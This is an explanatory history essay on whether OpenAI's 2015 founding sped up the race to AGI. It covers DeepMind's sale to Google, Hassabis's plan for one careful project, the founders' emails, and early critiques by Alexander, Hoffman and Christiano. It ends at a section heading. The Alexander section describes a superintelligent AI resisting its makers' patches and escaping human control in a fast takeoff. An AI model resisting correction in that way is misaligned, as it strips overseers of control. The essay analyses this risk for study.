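# Did the founding of OpenAI speed up the race to AGI?

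## DeepMind, Google and the plan for one careful project, 2010 to 2015

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded it as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. They feared that Google, which had bought the British company DeepMind in 2014, would otherwise control artificial general intelligence alone. People who worry about the dangers of AI have argued over that decision ever since. Some say it turned what could have been one careful project into a race and brought dangerous systems closer. The founders answered that nobody could stop the technology, and that having a second, public-minded laboratory was safer than having only one.

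Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safe or controllable they are. Developers working on the same thing are racing only when they move faster, or spend less on safety, because they fear that a rival will get there first. Acceleration means that a capability arrives earlier than it would have without some event, so judging it requires a comparison with a counterfactual, here a world in which nobody founded OpenAI in 2015. If, to use invented numbers, a capability arrived in 2022 and would otherwise have arrived in 2024, the acceleration is two years. The dispute is about the second date, which cannot be observed.

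Critics of OpenAI usually combine three claims: that its founding intensified competition, that it made capabilities arrive sooner, and that it raised the total risk. Each can be true without the others. A new laboratory can intensify competition without speeding up progress if it only hires away researchers who would have made the same discoveries at Google. It can speed up progress without a race if it publishes its methods and an incumbent that doesn't feel threatened builds on them. It can raise risk without doing either if it hands existing tools to people who misuse them. Risk can even fall while competition and speed both increase, if the worst danger was one company deciding alone how everyone would use AGI. Proof that companies hurried after 2015 would therefore not settle whether AGI came closer, or whether anyone is worse off if it did.

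### A company for AGI, and its sale

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build a machine that could do anything the brain could do, according to *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023). This was an unusual goal to raise money for at the time. Legg recalled on *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022) that AGI had been "lunatic fringe" and that people in the field would roll their eyes and walk away. In an interview for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jonathan Levin reminded Hassabis of the original ambition to solve intelligence and then solve everything else.

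DeepMind's founders were concerned about safety from the start. Legg and Hassabis met at a safety lecture, as Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby told Yascha Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who warned early about the dangers of the technology, introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm invested £1.4 million. But the founders did not want to hold back. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that the goal was to reduce the harms, not to stop or pause the technology. The three founders believed that they were the right people to take the risks because they understood them. Five years later, OpenAI's founders believed much the same about themselves.

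Musk invested in DeepMind after meeting Hassabis at a conference in 2012. Over lunch at SpaceX, his rocket company, Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars might preserve humanity if disaster struck Earth. Hassabis suggested that AI could be one such disaster, since machines might surpass people and dispose of them. According to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk sat silent for almost a minute, and soon put $5 million into DeepMind to watch what it was doing. A few weeks after the conversation, he described the company to his friend Larry Page, Google's chief executive. Musk may thus have helped bring about the sale that he later tried to stop, although Metz and colleagues trace Page's interest to a demonstration of DeepMind's software playing Atari video games.

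The price of researchers pushed Hassabis to sell DeepMind. In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students published a paper on a neural network, a program that learns from examples, which recognised everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered the three of them $12 million. Hinton turned it down and organised an auction, with Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind as bidders. DeepMind dropped out early. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, while it was still climbing, because he and his students wanted to work for Google. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. After the auction, he decided he had no choice but to sell. The auction took place three years before OpenAI was founded, which suggests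 that the contest for AI talent was already under way.

DeepMind was also running short of money. According to Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book on Hassabis and DeepMind, Thiel had given up on investing further by late 2012 because he found the company too expensive and the field too mainstream. Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. The founders set two conditions: no military use of their technology, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee any AGI. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money but would not accept the conditions. Mallaby writes that Zuckerberg also failed a test of Hassabis's, because he did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google accepted the conditions and paid $650 million according to the Times, or about $500 million according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic,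 and xAI saga* (2026).

Musk heard of the deal at the end of 2013, and he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise the money for a rival bid. They talked to Hassabis over Skype for an hour from a closet at a party in Los Angeles. According to Isaacson, Musk argued that Larry Page should not control the future of AI. The attempt failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Google bought Musk's share along with the rest of the company, so he made a profit but had no further say in DeepMind.

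### One project, with time to spare

The sale ended DeepMind's independence, but Hassabis could still hope for a single leading project, because Google could pay for the researchers and computing power it would need. Mallaby describes a vision of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on creating superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safely. The models for this centre were the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and the hidden space station in the novel *Ender's Game*. Mallaby connects the vision to the "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Hassabis's version was narrower, with one team far enough ahead to take its time.

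In Mallaby's account, the idea of one careful project came up occasionally in conversation. Hassabis's own fuller statements about it date from 2022 and 2026, long after events had made it obsolete, so any step-by-step account of the plan is partly a reconstruction.

The plan begins with recruiting the best researchers into one team, so that it pulls ahead and few people remain outside who could build a rival. The team then has to keep its lead. In remarks quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the rival OpenAI, described this step as DeepMind reaching AGI first and then using Google's lead to work on safety. Hassabis himself described slowing down earlier, before AGI arrives. He told Hannah Fry, who presents *DeepMind: The Podcast*, that in the "gray zone" near AGI the best thing might be to stop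 improving performance and study the systems in minute detail, perhaps even proving mathematically where their limits lie. He thought the world's greatest minds should then leave their other work to help. He called this "Avengers assembled", after the superhero team, and had already raised it with the mathematician Terence Tao.

Hassabis added another element in 2026, in a conversation with the interviewer Cleo Abram that appears in Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved*. In his ideal world, scientists would have approached AGI through something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many countries run together, and would have understood each step before taking the next. He thought this might take a decade or even two longer. Meanwhile, specialised systems would deliver the benefits. He imagined many more programs like AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict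 the shapes of proteins, leading to cures for cancer and new sources of energy. If such cures do not depend on AGI, the best reason for hurrying disappears, because sick people would lose much less from a slow approach.

A team that is two years ahead of its nearest rival can spend at most two years on safety before the rival catches up. Ten or twenty extra years of care would require a lead of that length or an agreement among everyone who is close. Hassabis did not tell Fry which he had in mind, and the answer affects how much harm a newcomer could do. Any strong new laboratory would directly damage a plan that relied on a lead, while a plan that relied on agreement could still succeed with one more party to persuade. By July 2026 Hassabis was calling for a government-backed agreement. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported his proposal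 for an American body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

DeepMind's ability to slow down depended on Google from January 2014, when Google bought it. Hassabis could hold back a valuable system only for as long as Google, which had a business to run, let him. He led the laboratory until the summer of 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that employees saw the new structure as shifting power from London to Google's headquarters in California.

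DeepMind was also only one of several groups working on AI. Google had a separate team, Google Brain, which had drawn attention in 2012 with a neural network that learned to recognize cats in YouTube videos. Hinton joined it after the auction. Facebook opened a laboratory at the end of 2013 under Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. Baidu, which had lost the auction, hired Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, in 2014. Microsoft had a large research arm, and in Seattle Oren Etzioni ran the nonprofit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) lists LeCun and Etzioni alongside Hassabis among the field's "heavy hitters" at a later gathering on AI risk.

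Several AI laboratories already existed when OpenAI was founded, so when people in this dispute speak of a "second laboratory", they mean the second one with serious money that openly aimed at AGI and gave safety as a reason for existing. Without OpenAI, several rich companies would still have been improving the same methods and bidding for the same few people. But there might have been, at least for a while, no competitor telling everyone that the prize was AGI. A race in the strict sense depends on what developers fear, and a company that does not believe in AGI will not cut corners to reach it first.

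### The meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board was the only part of the sale that gave outsiders a role in DeepMind's plans. Hassabis was setting it up inside Google the year Google bought DeepMind, according to an MIT Technology Review profile quoted by 9to5Google. He said with a laugh that his researchers were "still playing Atari games currently", but he thought the company should be aware of the possible downsides.

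More than eighteen months passed between the sale and the board's first meeting. Metz and colleagues report that it took place on 14 August 2015 in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk was a member. Page, Hassabis, Google chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. Isaacson calls it the "first and only meeting".

Musk concluded that the board was worthless, and he had some reason to. The founders had asked for independent oversight, but two of the people at the meeting ran the company the board was meant to oversee. Musk had also fallen out with Page over whether it would matter if machines replaced humanity, which probably contributed to his view.

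Mallaby presents the same meeting as a betrayal. In his account, Musk and Hoffman were invited in good faith, listened to DeepMind's plans, and then "used what they had heard to double-cross [Hassabis]". OpenAI was announced four months later, with Hoffman among its backers. Mallaby compares this to the biblical Fall for those who believed in a single project. He had exceptional access to Hassabis for the book, and his version is probably close to how Hassabis saw it.

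The order of events matters to both stories, and the accounts conflict. In Isaacson's account, Musk's disappointment with the board came first and led him to host dinners on how to counter Google, then to seek out President Obama, and finally to turn to Altman. But Isaacson puts the meeting with Obama in May 2015, three months before the August date that Metz and colleagues give for the board meeting. If their date is right, Musk was already looking for a counterweight to Google when he welcomed its leaders to SpaceX. Metz and colleagues also place the dinner with Altman that led to OpenAI a few weeks after a party in July, which is roughly when the board met, so it is unclear which came first. The August meeting therefore cannot have first turned Musk against Google's control of AI, since he had tried to block the sale of DeepMind in 2013, and he did not need to hear DeepMind's plans to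 want a rival. At most, he learned at the meeting how far along DeepMind was.

Before OpenAI existed, people who would soon be on opposite sides were discussing the central danger of AI together, though this doesn't show that they could have cooperated. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico. The programme included three hours on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI might improve itself at runaway speed. Musk and Bostrom were among the speakers, and Legg and Yudkowsky sat on the panel.

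Only the ethics board could have given outsiders a share in the decisions. It met once, with Google's own leaders present and a host who had tried to keep Google from getting DeepMind, so it was a weak test of cooperation. A board with written powers and no would-be competitors on it might have done better, but nobody tried one. Still, the board's failure counts against the strongest version of the charge, that OpenAI's founders broke up a working arrangement, because hardly any arrangement existed by August 2015. A milder charge still stands, that Musk and Hoffman had seats on the only body of its kind and put their money into a rival when they could have pressed for a second meeting.

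## The case for a second laboratory and the first objections, 2015 to 2017

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who was then running Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups, emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator start a Manhattan Project for AI, and thought it could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, but the researchers would get start-up-style pay if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". This was nearly three months before DeepMind's ethics board met at SpaceX. The exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages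 released through Musk's later lawsuit or published by OpenAI.

Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would try to build general AI before anyone else and then give it to individuals, because he thought the future would be safest if power were spread widely. He would start with seven to ten people. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

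Altman wanted to spread power widely, but he also wanted to build AGI first. These aims were in tension because whoever builds the first AGI controls it alone until they decide to share it. In Altman's plan, a committee of five would have made that decision, so he was asking people to trust a small group with good intentions, much as Hassabis was.

### Five premises

The founders never set out their argument formally. Pieced together from their emails and public statements, it runs roughly like this:

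1. People will build AGI whether or not anyone tries to stop them.
2. Google is ahead of everyone else.
3. AGI under the control of one company or person would be dangerous.
4. A new laboratory can reach the front of the field.
5. A nonprofit will handle AGI better than a company with shareholders would.

Of the founders' premises, Google's lead was the only one that anyone could check in 2015. They were betting that AGI could not be stopped, that a newcomer could catch up and that a nonprofit would behave well. Whether control by one company is dangerous depends partly on how AI turns out to work and partly on how bad one thinks living under that company's rule would be compared with dying.

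Nobody at OpenAI doubted that Google was ahead. On launch day Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". It was less clear how close Google was to AGI. In February 2016 Musk guessed that the chance of Google's DeepMind succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing, and that the field was still "doing pretty badly with language". He knew the research far better than Musk did, and if he was right there was less reason to hurry.

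Altman gave no reasons in his May email for thinking that AGI was unstoppable. He may well have been right, but people who cannot prevent something can still bring it forward by several years. Altman went from "it's going to happen anyway" to who should do it first, without asking whether one more rich laboratory would make it happen sooner. The founders could not have answered with a date, since they admitted in the launch announcement that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. But if extra years of preparation are worth having, as Hassabis thinks, this omission is the largest gap in the argument.

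OpenAI's founders discussed the fear of a single controller at their dinners. According to a book account quoted in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023), they considered whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and concluded that many competing systems would keep each other in check. Musk and Altman repeated this argument in a launch interview with Steven Levy of Wired, quoted in Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). When Levy asked whether they would be empowering "Dr. Evil", Musk said they had debated this quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He added that if a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else went wrong, there would be nothing to counteract it.

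Altman's answer assumes that defenders can stop an attacker of about the same strength. That is true of only some technologies. For example, a thousand well-meaning laboratories may not be able to make a vaccine before a pathogen from one malicious laboratory spreads. The founders did not say why it would be true of AI.

Musk has also given a more personal reason for founding OpenAI. Testifying in his lawsuit against the company in April 2026, he said that Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over future digital life-forms. He told the court that this insult was "the reason OpenAI exists" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). It can't be the whole reason, because Musk had already tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind in 2013, and Altman, who had no part in the quarrel, proposed the laboratory.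 A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* guessed that Musk would have found some other criticism of his competitors if Page had been more polite.

Still, the story matters for the argument because it can be read in two ways. One reading is that the problem was Page's indifference to whether humans survive, so someone better should control AGI, possibly Musk. The other is that nobody should have such power, including Musk. The founders did not have to choose between these readings in 2015, because both gave them a reason to compete with Google.

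They were also betting that a small newcomer could catch up. In February 2016 Sutskever wrote that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive computer clusters help but "play a less important role". If so, a laboratory with a few dozen of the right researchers could compete with a giant. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, hoped to attract them by presenting OpenAI as a neutral group that wanted humanity to win rather than any particular company. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. Within eighteen months Sutskever had come to think that hardware mattered much more than he had thought, and in January 2018 Musk wrongly declared OpenAI to be "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

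The better this bet turned out, though, the stronger the case against OpenAI became. The founders wanted a counterweight to Google, but a laboratory capable enough to be one might also push Google to move faster. A laboratory that stayed far behind could do neither.

OpenAI's founders soon felt the pressure of a race. In February 2016, ten weeks after the launch, Musk asked his colleagues to "imbue the company with a high sense of urgency". A few days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He said OpenAI would either get the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". These private emails, written at the time, show a founder pushing to move faster for fear of a rival. They are good evidence that the founding intensified competition, at least on OpenAI's side. They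 don't show that OpenAI spent less on safety as a result or that DeepMind sped up its research, although Altman heard on launch day that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits.

### "An AGI dictatorship"

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted to become an institution that could put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Being a nonprofit was supposed to make this possible. But three weeks before the launch, Musk had told Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

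By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars of computing power, and they began to negotiate over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published emails from these talks in response to Musk's lawsuit. Musk wanted to be chief executive. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, reported that he seemed "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60 percent. In an email of 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he added that this would change quickly. He imagined a board that might grow to sixteen members, on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

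On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but they had seen in the negotiation how much it mattered to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying he hated the job. They feared that he would keep his control as the company got closer to AGI, whatever he intended now. OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", they wrote, and they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create one. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

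Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He told them they could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not fund it until they firmly committed to stay. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk left OpenAI the following February, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit.

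OpenAI chose to publish these emails while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to choose ones that made him look bad. But Sutskever and Brockman also criticised Altman and themselves. They told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, and wondered whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had been ready to "sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug" because their shares looked good enough.

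This weakens the premise that a nonprofit will behave better. Less than two years after the launch, people who had joined OpenAI to prevent one man from controlling AGI came close to giving that control to another, partly because they were thinking about their shares. They were able to refuse because Musk needed them to build anything and because Altman, by their account, had stood his ground. Power was divided among a few people who did not entirely trust each other, and this protected OpenAI. Such a division does not depend on being a nonprofit.

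Without OpenAI, Musk would have had no AGI laboratory to try to take over in 2017. Every new laboratory strong enough to restrain the others could also add to the total risk, because it is one more place where someone might gain sole control of AGI. The founders could reply that each would-be dictator is less likely to succeed when there are several, and this is probably true as long as the laboratories stay roughly equal in strength.

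In January 2018 Brockman described how he thought OpenAI should compete. He wanted it to remain a nonprofit if possible and to work harder on safety, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wrote that OpenAI should let it be known that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". So at least one founder had seen the danger that critics were warning about and proposed to deal with it by promising to lose if necessary, though such a promise is easy to make while AGI is far away.

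### Alexander and the bomb in every household

Scott Alexander's essay appeared six days after the launch. It mostly attacks the idea of giving AI away, which Altman had seemed to promise when he told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. The essay opens with a fable set in 1920, in which some worried people want to prevent any one country from monopolising the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can assemble from the parts of a Model T car, but that destroys the hemisphere if the builder makes a mistake. They post the instructions to every household, which prevents a monopoly, but everyone is dead within a week.

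Alexander thinks the main danger is that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, whereas talk of Dr. Evil assumes that somebody will. He imagines a contest between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral skips the testing and so wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. The hope was that the best researchers would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, who would then have the advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download and run it while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace for everyone.

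How bad this is depends on how quickly AI gets from roughly human ability to far beyond it (its "takeoff") and on how easy it is to control. Alexander accepts that OpenAI's approach makes sense if takeoff is slow and control is easy. Many AIs of about the same ability will then exist side by side, people will have time to adjust them, and the main question will be who owns them. He doubts that the world is like this. He points out that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. Human intelligence also seems to be limited by arbitrary constraints, such as the size of head that fits through a birth canal. He therefore suspects that once researchers have a few basic principles, the rest may be a matter of simulating more neurons. In a fast takeoff, there would be hardly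 any time between the first useful AI and the point where nobody controls the AIs any more, so sharing them would achieve nothing.

Alexander expects control to be hard because computers do what people tell them, which is often different from what people mean. His example is Google Maps, which still sometimes directs drivers over a cliff after years of work by excellent engineers. Google can patch the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist a patch. Testing a weak system would not show how it would behave once it was much stronger and had many more ways to cause trouble. Preventing such failures would take long and careful work on weak systems, and he argues that publishing the research would leave no time for it. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the essay adds that he thinks AI development will in fact be fast and dangerous.

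Alexander then considers a reply the founders might have made, that monopoly was dangerous enough to justify the risk. A company might dominate AI as Microsoft once dominated personal computers, but competitors overtook Microsoft, and governments can break companies up. Rich people might get better AI than poor people, which he considers far less serious than extinction. The third possibility is a company whose AI makes it stronger than the state. A government would notice and act long before this happened, unless the AI improved too fast for anyone to react. Alexander concludes that the frightening kind of monopoly requires such a fast takeoff, and that in a fast takeoff, publishing the research is the worst thing to do.

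This is a clever argument, and the founders' public statements contain no answer to it. But it relies heavily on governments to restrain companies. A company with very capable AI might gain influence over officials and voters without looking like a threat, and a state that is slow to understand the technology could act too late. Alexander also treats rule by Google as almost a joke ("So Google takes over the world? Fine."). Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction will weigh the two risks differently. He also says little about a slow takeoff in which AI is still hard to control. In that case, publication would spread systems that nobody fully understands, but people would also have years to see what was going wrong.

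Alexander ends by saying that conversations with people in the field gave him the impression that several careless teams were already rushing ahead faster than anyone expected. OpenAI looked to him like "an act of desperation", a high-risk attempt by Dr. Good to get in front and do at least some safety research. People who cite him against OpenAI tend to leave this ending out. He was frightened of what OpenAI might release, but he did not accuse it of starting the race.

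### How open was OpenAI meant to be?

On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the archive wrote to Musk with Alexander's objection. The sender mentioned interviews in which Musk and Altman had praised open-source AI, and said Musk surely realised that openness was no "panacea" for the safety problem. The sender added that there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world, linked to Alexander's essay, and asked for counter-arguments.

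Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and Sutskever replied within the hour. He fairly summarised Alexander's argument that if takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He conceded the point and wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

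Sutskever expressed this view three weeks after Altman had told Levy that everything would be available to everyone. But in November 2015 Altman had already planned a rule that the board must consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the launch announcement the day it came out, including a call for AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The page now on OpenAI's site has only "as possible". Alexander quoted the sentence without "safely" less than a week after the launch, so either someone changed it very early or he trimmed it. By March 2016 Brockman was drafting a more careful answer for a fact-checker at Wired. He wrote that OpenAI was giving away its research for now, but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits.

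Sutskever's reply deals with the worst case Alexander described, but it undermines much of the founders' argument that many AIs in many hands would keep each other in check. If OpenAI stopped sharing as AGI approached, that check would disappear just when it was needed, and the public would have to trust OpenAI to share the benefits of something only it could build. The remaining argument, for a better-intentioned competitor to Google, is respectable but depends almost entirely on the nonprofit behaving well. Careless developers could also still use anything OpenAI had published in its early years. And since Sutskever wanted openness partly for recruitment, it was also a way of competing with Google for staff.

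### Hoffman's charge and the replies

The people who had worried longest about AI were polite about OpenAI in public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that grew out of Yudkowsky's work, welcomed the new laboratory on launch day. Its director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) that he had been talking to Altman and Brockman, was excited to see OpenAI "joining the space" and was optimistic that it would produce alignment research (work on making AI do what people want) as well as capabilities research. In November 2021 he struck out the sentence and added a correction. He remembered feeling "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism", but had expressed only the optimism. He said he had meant that OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organisation and that he hoped it would also do a good deal of alignment research.

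A reader in 2015 would have concluded that MIRI approved of OpenAI. In spring 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman (not Reid Hoffman, who helped fund OpenAI) wrote in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that he had asked many people concerned about AI risk and found none who would personally defend OpenAI "as conceived". He may have asked a narrow circle, but Soares's correction suggests that he was right about how much pessimism people were keeping to themselves.

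Hoffman argues that if OpenAI and DeepMind are working on things that lead to superintelligence, OpenAI makes an arms race more likely. DeepMind used to have a comfortable lead and could have taken the time to check its work before doing anything dangerous. With a credible competitor close behind, each team may fear that the other will release something unsafe, and may skip precautions to get there first. Good intentions on both sides do not prevent this, because each team trusts itself more than its rival. Hoffman adds that OpenAI's publications help create more rivals, who may care less about safety.

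He thought it more likely, however, that neither laboratory was on course to build superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI's ordinary research was a fine public good, but calling it safety work would draw money, attention and talented people away from groups such as MIRI that studied the long-term problem. He thus accused OpenAI of increasing the danger in both cases, though in the second it would not bring AGI any closer.

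Several people who replied to Hoffman thought he had the facts wrong. One commenter pointed out that no sensible definition of the field would leave out the older groups at Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu. Facebook's group even openly mentioned human-level intelligence as a goal. Hoffman conceded that he might have overestimated DeepMind, perhaps because Hassabis was good at self-promotion. Andrew Schreiber agreed that an arms race was developing but thought that DeepMind, supposedly the careful leader, had done far more than OpenAI to cause it by showing what its AI could do. Its program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one and had then won sixty games in a row against other professionals. Schreiber expected governments in East Asia, where Go has a huge following, to respond strongly.

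Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then working at OpenAI, wrote the most thorough reply, speaking for himself. He agreed that it is generally harder to coordinate N+1 groups than N, but he thought Hoffman overstated the effect and that one more well-intentioned group was nearly as likely to help coordination as to harm it. He thought the real disagreement was whether OpenAI would be more committed than others to making AI go well. He asked whether Hoffman, if he were Musk and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive, would really leave it to them and hope for the best just because one more player makes things worse, all else being equal.

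It's a good question, and Hoffman did not answer it directly. But Christiano also wrote that a monopoly on AI development had "always been extremely remote". He was defending openness, since publishing could hardly destroy a monopoly that was so unlikely to exist. His claim weakens Hoffman's picture of a DeepMind with time to spare, and it weakens the founders' case at least as much, because they had started OpenAI to prevent such a monopoly. Their fear still has some basis, because Google might have reached AGI first without being the only developer. Christiano also conceded that openness makes it easier for more people to do AI research and therefore harder to coordinate them, but he expected the effect of 2017's publications to be small compared with access to hardware and researchers.

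In his answer to Christiano, Hoffman wrote that if OpenAI was not going to be one of the very few leaders, its main effect was "eating up unjustified buzz", which would slow down both AI and AI safety, with the greater effect on safety. He added in a footnote that if OpenAI did not exist, its researchers would presumably be doing AI research somewhere else. So one of OpenAI's fiercest early critics thought it might be raising the risk while slightly delaying AGI.

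Others on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI risk write, discussed Hoffman's post at length. One commenter wrote that Gym and Universe, two free OpenAI toolkits for training and testing AI programs, had "probably made the world slightly worse, by slightly accelerating AI progress", but thought OpenAI might make up for this if it used its reputation to spread concern about safety. Jeffrey Ladish made a similar case on Hoffman's blog. He argued that machine learning researchers would not listen to MIRI because it had produced nothing they recognised as an advance, whereas a laboratory with real results could change how the field thought. Another LessWrong commenter defended the founders' original reason and argued that an exclusive monopoly was the greater danger. Nobody in either discussion tried to estimate how much sooner any advance in AI would arrive.

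### The $30 million seat

Just before Hoffman wrote his post, Open Philanthropy, which advised Moskovitz on giving away his fortune, gave OpenAI $30 million, its largest grant up to then. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

In an explanation that Hoffman quotes in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit of its grant to come from a partnership with OpenAI, especially the chance to "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues". It thought general support would probably do some good as well, but it did not claim that OpenAI needed the money.

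The grant to OpenAI is weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of the founders' argument. By 2017 the laboratory existed and was hiring some of the best people in the field, so even a funder who wished it had never started could sensibly pay for a say in what it did next. Sarah Constantin, replying to Hoffman's first post, complained that Open Philanthropy had not compared OpenAI with other groups working on safety. She also pointed out that good influence in private is very hard for outsiders to check.

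Thirty million dollars was only 3% of what OpenAI's backers had promised, so Hoffman thought OpenAI must have been getting something else in return for the board seat, and he believed that this was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. If the money did matter to OpenAI, he thought that was worse, because it would enlarge an organisation he considered dangerous. A commenter answered that OpenAI already had famous founders, full funding and all the talent it wanted, and might simply have valued Karnofsky's advice. Hoffman was less concerned about people who already followed the subject than about newcomers. He worried that someone looking for a way to help with AI safety a year later would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list of safety grants, notice that MIRI and the others had not spoken out against it, and take this for a consensus.

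## What theory says about adding a competitor

Hoffman and Christiano argued about the effect of one more laboratory without putting numbers on it. An example with invented figures shows how much that effect can vary. Suppose one laboratory has a steady 5% chance each year of building AGI. The average wait is one divided by that chance, or 20 years. If an equally good laboratory opens and works independently, the combined chance is about 10% a year, and the average wait falls to about 10 years. But the newcomer might hire some of the incumbent's researchers. If the incumbent's chance drops to 4% and the newcomer has only 2%, the combined chance is about 6% and the wait is about 17 years. If the chances are 3% and 2%, the wait is about 20 years again, and the newcomer has changed only who is likely to win. If they are 2.5% and 2%, the wait is over 22 years, which could happen if splitting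 up a good team wastes some of its talent.

A new laboratory brings AGI closer if it adds people and money to the field, but much less, or not at all, if it only moves them from other laboratories. Even added effort helps less when the laboratories' chances of success are not independent. If both need faster chips to make further progress, for example, the second laboratory helps very little. But the newcomer may also raise the incumbent's own chance of reaching AGI, because the incumbent uses the newcomer's published ideas or because its managers worry about the competition and spend more.

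The example leaves out progress, since each year's outcome is independent of earlier years and no laboratory can get ahead. It also leaves out safety. Assessing risk requires a model in which laboratories can choose how careful to be.

### Paying for safety with a lead

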